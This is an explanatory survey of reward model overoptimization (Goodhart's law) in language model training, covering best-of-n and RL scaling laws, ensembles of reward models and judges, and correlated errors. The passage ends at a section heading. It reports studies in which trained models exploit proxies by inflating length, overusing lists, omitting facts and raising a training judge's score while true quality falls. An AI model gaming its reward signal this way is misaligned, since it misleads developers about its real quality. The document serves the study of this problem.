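# Making proxies robust to optimization: ensembles, pessimism, hidden metrics and revision

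## Proxies, optimization and what it means to delay divergence

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of a true goal they cannot measure directly. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, universities use citation counts as a proxy for the value of research, and AI developers use the output of a scoring model as a proxy for the quality of a chatbot's answers. Proxies are useful because they usually move together with the true goal, at least over the range of cases that somebody has checked. Optimization tends to leave that range, and at some point the proxy score keeps rising while the true goal stalls or falls. This is called divergence. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy past the point where the true goal is highest.

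The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, although *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with recognizing it first. Campbell saw people exploit the measures used to judge them. In one of Manheim's examples, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking questions. Students will then ask more questions, but some of these will only use up class time.

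OpenAI ran into a fairly harmless case in its own training. A reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality was meant to flag good answers, but it happened to favour metaphors about mythical creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of them but only 2.5% of responses. The company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and that it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

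### Reward models and how developers optimize them

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, which is trained to score outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of the same text and asked which was better. They then trained a model to predict the log odds that a given summary would win such a comparison, and used its output as the reward to train the summarizer further. Later work has largely kept this way of building reward models.

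Two common ways to optimize against a reward model are best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model step by step so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Most researchers measure how heavily a model has been optimized by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the optimized model and its starting model. This is the average, over outputs from the optimized model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the optimized model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, if the optimized model produces only one particular tenth of what the starting model would produce, in the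 same proportions, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the formula with a single integral. Each possible output has a percentile u, between 0 and 1, when outputs are ranked by proxy score. For a single draw from the starting model, u is uniform, with density 1. The best of n draws falls at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density gives the formula. The result is about 1.4 nats for ten samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand, so it grows very slowly with n.

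Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound rather than an exact value. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely. Best-of-n can at most always pick the better one, which puts it log 2 (0.69 nats) from the original model, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws rarely contain the same output twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

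In reinforcement learning the KL divergence often appears in the objective as well. The model then maximizes

average reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, added such a penalty to keep the trained model from drifting too far. The reason for it is that a reward model learns from outputs resembling those of the starting model, and its scores are less trustworthy elsewhere.

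### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to plot the true goal against the amount of optimization, but collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

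The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fitted the results:

- for best-of-n, gold score = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's score is set to zero, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimization raises the score at first, and β is the strength of whatever eventually lowers it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to n = 60,000. They are less confident of the reinforcement learning curve near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

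Why should the score fall at all, instead of just rising more slowly than the proxy? Noise is not enough to explain it. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average only

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true score. With equal variances that is half a point. The return is disappointing but always positive, so the true score never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a different kind of error, in which optimization carries the outputs away from the data on which the proxy learned. A reward model may have seen only cases where the longer answer was the better one. It will go on rewarding length well after length has stopped helping.

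The gold model is itself only a stand-in for what people want, so the setup can't measure any mismatch between the two. The researchers also judged the language models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

The same general pattern has appeared with newer models and other kinds of proxy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a list of written criteria. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, about twenty times as expensive, grade the same answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A judge that was merely too generous would raise its whole curve by a constant,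 which could not produce this pattern. Yang and colleagues concede, however, that the stronger judge's errors might also have changed as the model changed.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve fitted their data well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the exact formula probably deserves less weight than the shape.

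Optimizing a proxy does not always make the true reward fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small artificial environments such as grid worlds, paired a true reward with proxies at varying distances from it, and increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Where the proxy was close enough to the true reward, maximizing the proxy did no damage.

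### Three things that "delay" can mean

The best-of-n curve can be used to work out what a remedy would have to do. It peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 (illustrative values, not measurements), the true score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The gain is gone at d = 5, and beyond that the optimized model is worse than the one it started from.

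If a remedy halves β, the peak moves out to d = 5 and rises to 2.5, so the true score is now highest where it had previously fallen back to zero. Here the peak both moves and rises, but with other changes to α and β it can do one without the other.

| Effect of the remedy | α | β | Peak at d = | KL at the peak (nats) | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
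| β halved | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Peak moves but does not rise | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Peak rises but does not move | 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Fall removed | 1 | 0 | none | none | no limit |

A claim that a remedy "delays" overoptimization can mean at least three things. It may mean that the peak comes later, so that more optimization is safe. This helps a developer who cannot control the optimizer well, even if the best attainable result stays the same. It may mean that the peak is higher, so that a developer who knows when to stop gets a better result. Or it may mean that the fall disappears, which is a much stronger claim, because on this curve any β above zero, however small, eventually produces a fall.

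The last claim is easy to confuse with the other two in experiments. If a test stops at d = 2.5 with β = 0.1, the true score is 1.875 and still rising, so the data can't show whether the fall has been postponed or eliminated. Testing further can also take far more samples. Under the best-of-n formula, 6.25 nats takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and 25 nats would take around 200 billion. Reinforcement learning reaches large KL values far more easily, but it follows the other curve, which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so the location of the peak is extremely sensitive to β.

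Values of d are also not comparable between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and a model can drift far in directions that affect neither score. A remedy that moves the peak from 2.5 to 5 under best-of-n may have a larger or smaller effect under reinforcement learning, and only a separate experiment can show which.

### Remedies that change the measurement

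Institutions were repairing their proxies long before machine learning existed, and Manheim collects the main strategies. Diversification means using several measures when a single one would leave out parts of the goal. If a school's score depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school is under pressure to cut science, art and physical education, and even a rough measure of those subjects reduces that pressure. Aggregation combines the measures into a single number, which limits how much any one of them can distort behaviour. The machine learning counterpart is an ensemble of reward models, which reduces overoptimization in experiments. Manheim warns that extra measures do little if people can exploit all of them in the same way, as when pupils cheat on the tests in every subject.

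Three further strategies keep the optimizer uncertain about the measure. With a secret metric, participants know the goal but not how it will be measured, just as students know an exam's subject but not its questions. Post-hoc specification means choosing the metric, or the weights within it, only after everyone has acted. Randomization leaves part of the formula to chance, so gaming one component may bring no reward. Monitoring instead means expecting metrics to go wrong over time and setting dates to review them. A company that pays its staff for sales can track repeat purchases and customer satisfaction, which both fall when selling becomes too aggressive.

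Machine learning researchers have added pessimism, which Manheim's list does not include separately. Pessimism scores each option by a lower estimate of its value, so uncertainty about the value lowers the score. An output unlike anything in the reward model's training data therefore has to overcome a penalty to be chosen.

All of these have drawbacks, and Manheim lists desiderata to weigh them against. A metric should be cheap (cost), the data for it should exist (availability), and it should give feedback quickly enough to be useful (immediacy). Participants should be able to understand it (simplicity). It should match the actual goal without favouring some groups over others (fairness), both sides should believe that nobody is manipulating it (trust), and it should in fact be hard to manipulate (non-corruptibility).

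The strategies that protect best against gaming tend to do badly on other criteria. Secrecy undermines trust and becomes less effective as people infer the metric from who gets rewarded, so Manheim recommends it mostly for metrics that evaluators use once and then replace. Post-hoc specification delays feedback and gives evaluators discretion they can abuse. Random rewards may strike participants as unfair. Some of these drawbacks matter much less when the participant is a language model in training, which has no legal claim to a transparent grading scheme. Cost and immediacy still matter a great deal, since a reward has to be computable for every output at every step.

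### Limiting the optimizer instead

Manheim also lists "limiting maximization", a different kind of remedy. It leaves the measure as it is and limits how people use it, for example by paying salespeople a bonus for reaching a target and nothing extra for exceeding it. Changing the measure alters the curve's α or β, while limiting the optimizer only determines where on the existing curve to stop. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, perfect stopping yields at most 1.25.

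When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They cautioned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. The result has since appeared in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking, as assessed by a gold-standard judge. The penalty can also hold back learning that developers want. In *CARE-RFT*'s (2026) experiments, it preserved a model's factual accuracy and calibration, but the model improved less at mathematics than one trained without it.

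Stopping early is also difficult because developers must know where the true score peaks, and they cannot see that score during ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall after the peak in their setting. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

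## Averaging several proxies: independent errors and shared errors

The simplest ensemble averages the scores of several proxies. This helps if the proxies make different mistakes, because an output that exploits one of them then gains little from the rest. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the same human preferences. If one overrates bullet points and another overrates exclamation marks, averaging cuts each error to a fifth of its size. But if the human raters were biased towards long answers, all five models will overrate length, and averaging won't reduce that error.

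### Private and shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this distinction into a formula. A judge here is anything that scores outputs, whether a trained reward model or a language model with grading instructions. For a given prompt, judge j gives an answer the score

true quality + offset + c + uⱼ

The offset is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. The shared error c varies between answers but is the same for all judges, while the private error uⱼ differs between judges. Both errors average zero over the possible answers and are independent of each other.

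Let σ² be the variance of one judge's total error, c + uⱼ, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors. Two judges have only c in common, so c has variance ρσ² and each private error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J judges leaves c as it was and divides the private variance by J. The variance of the averaged error is therefore

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The formula also holds when the errors do not split into a shared part and independent parts, provided all judges have the same error variance σ² and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of all pairs of judges. The variance of the sum of J errors has J variance terms of σ² and J(J − 1) covariance terms that average ρσ². Taking the mean of the errors divides this total by J².

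Fully independent judges would have an averaged error variance of σ²/J. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would be as reliable as the panel:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With five judges and ρ = 0, the variance falls to 0.20σ². With ρ = 0.4 it falls only to 0.52σ², which makes the five judges equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ² (0.4σ² here) and the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ. Each cell in the table gives the variance of the averaged error as a multiple of σ², with the effective number of judges in brackets.

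| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 5 | 0.20 (5) | 0.36 (2.8) | 0.52 (1.9) |
| 10 | 0.10 (10) | 0.28 (3.6) | 0.46 (2.2) |
| 100 | 0.01 (100) | 0.21 (4.8) | 0.41 (2.5) |
| No limit | 0 (no limit) | 0.20 (5) | 0.40 (2.5) |

### Searching for overrated answers

Variance describes typical errors, while an optimizer seeks out extreme ones. Suppose best-of-n picks from K candidate answers by their average score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, leaving the offset aside, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

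√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the averaged error. The proof assumes errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. For such an error z, the mean of e^(tz) is at most e^(t²v/2) for every t. The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, and the exponential of the largest is no more than the sum of all K exponentials. Taking logarithms gives a bound of (log K)/t + tv/2 for any positive t, and choosing t = √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible.

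With σ = 1 and 100 candidates, the bound is 3.0 for a single judge, 1.4 for five independent judges and 2.2 for five judges with ρ = 0.4. Adding more judges with ρ = 0.4 would never lower it below 1.9.

Averaging lets a developer search more candidates before the bound reaches a given value. The bound depends on the product of v and log K, so halving the variance offsets squaring the number of candidates. A single judge choosing among 100 candidates has the same bound as the five correlated judges choosing among about 7,000, or five independent judges choosing among ten billion. With ρ = 0.4, the equivalent number of candidates cannot exceed 100,000, however many judges the developer averages. Since log K is roughly the KL divergence of best-of-n, averaging multiplies the amount of optimization a developer can apply for the same bound by about the effective number of judges. Shared error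 limits that factor to 1/ρ.

All this assumes that σ and ρ stay the same during the search. Once outputs leave the region that the proxies learned from, errors may be larger and more alike. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved given everything the search has already tried. They do not claim this for a language model in training, whose outputs and errors change together. The bound also excludes heavy-tailed errors, which averaging does not control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that such errors can make further optimization harmful.

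### Why agreement is weak evidence

When several judges agree on a score, it is tempting to trust it. Disagreement is easy to compute, as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean. Afrin and Shihab show that, once the judges have a common offset, its expected value is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

which is the private variance multiplied by (J − 1)/J. The shared error raises or lowers all the scores together, so it drops out.

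For a panel of five judges with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the expected disagreement is 0.48 and the averaged error has variance 0.52. For a second panel with the same σ² but ρ = 0.9, the expected disagreement is only 0.08 but the error variance is 0.92, so the panel that looks more certain is much less reliable. Penalizing disagreement therefore does not correct errors that the judges share.

No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can separate true quality from an error that all the judges share. If we add to the true quality any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero, and subtract h from every judge's error, every score stays the same. For example, if five judges all give long answers two extra points, either long answers really are two points better or all five judges overrate them by two points, and the scores would be the same in both cases.

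Measuring shared error therefore requires an outside anchor, such as a program that checks mathematical answers or a careful human review. If the anchor has errors with variance τ² that are independent of the judges' errors, they add τ² to the measured shared error and make the judges look more alike than they are. To correct this, the researcher can use two anchors with independent errors, compute the judges' errors against each one, and take the covariance between the two sets, in which the anchors' noise cancels.

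Suitable pairs are hard to find, though. Afrin and Shihab used two held-out judges from different model families as anchors, and the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The anchors therefore agreed least on tasks with no checkable answer, where developers most need them.

Averaging still helped somewhat in their tests. They had a small language model write 32 candidate answers to each of 320 mathematics problems, and compared every panel that could be drawn from five judges. On the 120 problems kept for testing, the average of all five picked a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. A perfect judge would have been right on about 37% of the problems, since the rest had no correct candidate. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean.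 Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so these figures are rough.

### The limit of a very large ensemble

Best-of-n only selects among finished answers, but Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The known ideal solution to that problem multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

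The theorem applies to reward models drawn independently from a single distribution, such as those produced by repeated training runs with different random seeds. Let r̄ be the mean reward over that distribution. The gap in true reward between a model optimized against the average of J reward models and one optimized against r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√J.

If r̄ equals the true reward, the limit is the best model available at that λ. This requires the reward models to be jointly unbiased, meaning that their individual errors cancel across the distribution. A constant error on all answers to a prompt is harmless because the rescaling removes it. If the reward models share a bias, the ensemble converges just as reliably to the model that is optimal for the biased reward. The difference between r̄ and the true reward corresponds to the shared error c, which the optimizer can exploit even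 if the ensemble is infinitely large.

The speed of convergence also depends on how hard the developer optimizes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the difference in true reward between models trained on two different reward functions. The bound is the typical distance between the two functions, times the standard deviation of the true reward, times a constant that can be as large as

exp(2R/λ)/λ

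where R is the largest reward in absolute value. For R = 1, this is 7.4 at λ = 1, 109 at λ = 0.5 and nearly five billion at λ = 0.1. Because the gap shrinks only with the square root of J, going from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 could take over 200 times as many reward models to keep the same guarantee. These are worst-case values, and real ensembles may do far better. But the theorem gives no assurance that an ensemble large enough for gentle optimization will also be large enough for strong optimization.

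### Panels of language-model judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine language models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

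All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous labels were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly raised the correlation, to 0.46.

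Kohli's results suggest that ambiguous sentence pairs explain only a small part of the similarity between the models. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, and differences in difficulty accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap between the real and simulated majorities.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 models on the same kind of data and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, so more than tripling the panel gained almost nothing. They add that the number depends on what the panel is for. The 32 models' votes reproduced the full spread of human opinion as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people did. A measure of how varied the errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5, but varied errors do not guarantee an accurate average.

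Choosing the better of two answers is closer to what a reward model does. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges on this task, using five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had an error correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

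Even so, the frontier panel's majority vote was right on 93% of a set of 400 comparisons, against 60% for the ten open-weight judges. The effective number measures only what averaging adds to a panel's individual judges, so it is a poor guide for choosing between panels.

A panel with few effective votes can also work well. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models with three prompts each checked product descriptions at Amazon. The 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority beat every individual judge. An expert reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, so unanimity had more support there than in Kohli's test. However, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%, and the sample included only cases where the panel had also confirmed an existing label.

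| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

These studies measured the panels' errors on ordinary material, not on outputs optimized against the panels. They also mostly measured errors across different questions, whereas the bound for best-of-n depends on errors across different answers to the same question. The correlations are the best available indication of ρ, but they could be too low for outputs that a search has selected for fooling the panel.

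### Whether more varied judges would help

One objection is that these panels were not diverse enough, and that judges from more model families would make more independent mistakes. In principle this would help, since the formulas show that halving ρ from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles the ceiling from 2.5 judges to 5. But using judges from different families may not lower ρ by that much.

Using models from different families barely reduced the correlation between their errors in Kohli's panel. The correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, which raises the ceiling on the effective number of independent models only from 2.3 to 2.6. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, because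 the best models tended to fail on the same items. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from mixing providers at the frontier, with correlations of 0.40 among Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different providers.

The Amazon data are more favourable to the objection. The correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, which would raise the ceiling from 1.9 to 2.9. But each family contributed only one model, so "within a family" meant the same model with a different prompt. The comparison therefore shows that a new model adds more than a new prompt. Asking the same model again with the same prompt adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from small Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

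Differences in capability seem to do more than differences in developer to make judges' errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Yet the three frontier models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%, because weaker judges make more errors, even if those errors are more independent.

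Selecting judges by their measured errors can avoid some of this trade-off. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they found a panel that was more accurate by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made more varied errors. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated one another. The method needs trusted labels to show which errors the models share. The gains may also be smaller on new data, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items.

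Human panels can share errors too. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 experts to predict which of two web page designs had won in real trials. The experts agreed with each other fairly often but predicted no better than chance, and the panel was equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Dooskin's company sells automated predictions of this kind, so it has a stake in the comparison. Still, people who have learned the same professional rules of thumb are likely to make the same mistakes, and a human panel is a useful check on other judges only to the extent that its errors differ from theirs.

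## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

The formulas for averaged errors assume that a proxy's errors stay the same during the search. Training experiments work without that assumption. Researchers optimize a language model against an ensemble of reward models, sometimes for thousands of steps, and track its gold score.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning several scores for the same answer into one reward:

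- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score that any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

In the third rule, λ sets how heavily disagreement between the reward models is penalized, and it is separate from the weight of the KL penalty. Of the three rules, only the minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic. The table applies the rules to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

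| Answer | True quality | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.8 from all five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 3 from all five | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the worse of A and B higher because one model badly overrates it, but both cautious rules rank the better one higher. C scores higher than B under every rule because all five models overrate C by two points.

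Taking the minimum score protects against overrating an answer as long as at least one member does not overrate it, and the method has no setting to tune. However, a good answer can be rejected because a single member scores it too low. The variance penalty has a similar drawback, because it lowers the combined score whether the outlying model's score is too high or too low.

### Why the scores need a common zero

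When a reward model is trained on comparisons, its predicted probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore changes no prediction, so each training run may end up with a different constant.

Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 0, and a second model scores them 10 and 12. The minimum is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so the first answer wins and the second model has no influence. If the second model's constant were 11 points lower, its scores would be −1 and 1, the minimums would be −1 and 0, and the second answer would win. The same shift also changes which answer wins under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, because the gap between the two models' constants counts as disagreement. It doesn't change which answer has the higher mean, because it lowers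 both means equally.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless for ordinary reward models. They add a training term that penalizes the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. This pushes the scores of the preferred and rejected answers towards being equal and opposite, so that zero means roughly the same thing for every model in the ensemble. Models that learn from labels on single answers, such as "factually consistent" or "not consistent", don't need this correction.

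### Synthetic labels: almost no overoptimization

Coste and colleagues followed the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to measure overoptimization. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers written by a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

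They then trained five proxy reward models on identical data. In most experiments, each model had 44 million parameters. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With noisy labels, selecting answers by the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimization. Selecting by the minimum or with a variance penalty did not at any n tested, so if gold scores peak under those rules, they do so beyond 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, the final gold scores of ensembles were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. Without label noise, the improvement was up to about 30%.

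The second optimizer was PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this training, which ran for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, which significantly reduced its final score.

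The variance between members suggests why the cautious rules worked. With noisy labels, it grew by about 2.5 times when PPO maximized the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty. Maximizing the mean evidently drew the language model towards outputs that some members overrated. Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little. The gains also persisted when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the language model.

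### Human labels: errors that every member endorses

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human judgments instead. To find out how different the members of an ensemble need to be, they varied the random seed in both pretraining, when a model learns from general text, and fine-tuning, when it learns to score answers. Combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

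The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on both the summarization and the assistant task. Similar accuracy on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that two models will choose the same outputs.

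The researchers built ensembles of five and used a larger reward model to judge the results. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, this judge preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting model in the following share of cases, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule for the ensembles:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
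| Five models with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

How the rewards were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although cautious rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries when the reward models were smaller. Taking the minimum did worse overall than the other rules.

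Reinforcement learning took the language models much further from their starting point, and the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single reward models, in many cases with ensembles that shared their pretraining, and rarely with ensembles that did not. Even the most varied ensembles had failures that all their members endorsed:

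- About 8% of the assistant answers in the human preference data took the form of a list. After training against the ensemble, the share was about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that commits to less has less to get wrong.

Human raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model learned this tendency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well when a decision is close, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The lists are harder to explain, because preferred and rejected answers in the data contained them equally often.

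### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 samples for best-of-n, a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, so they did not test the range in which Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules kept working. Both teams also found that ensembles alone could not always prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning. They disagree about whether combining an ensemble with a modest KL penalty solves the problem, and three features of the experiments probably explain most of that disagreement.

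The source of the labels matters most. In the synthetic experiment, the gold model both labelled the data and judged the outcome. If it favoured long answers and the proxies learned to do the same, this counted as success. Flipping labels at random adds noise but no consistent bias, so it is unlikely to make the five proxies err in the same way. Human raters have consistent biases, and every ensemble member trained on their judgments can learn them.

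The length of training also differed. Coste and colleagues plotted the gold score at successive points of a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model for each weight of the KL penalty, roughly until it stopped improving. They argue that a model partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance from its starting point. If so, a curve from a single run understates how far the reward model could be exploited with longer training.

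The last difference is how the outputs were judged. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their larger reward model might share errors with the ensemble, since it had learned from the same preference data. So they also had PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen those data, compare outputs. PaLM 2 rated the ensemble-trained models above those trained on a single reward model, but its comparisons also showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model had. The researchers found the lists and the copied passages only by looking through the outputs by hand.

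### Cheaper ensembles

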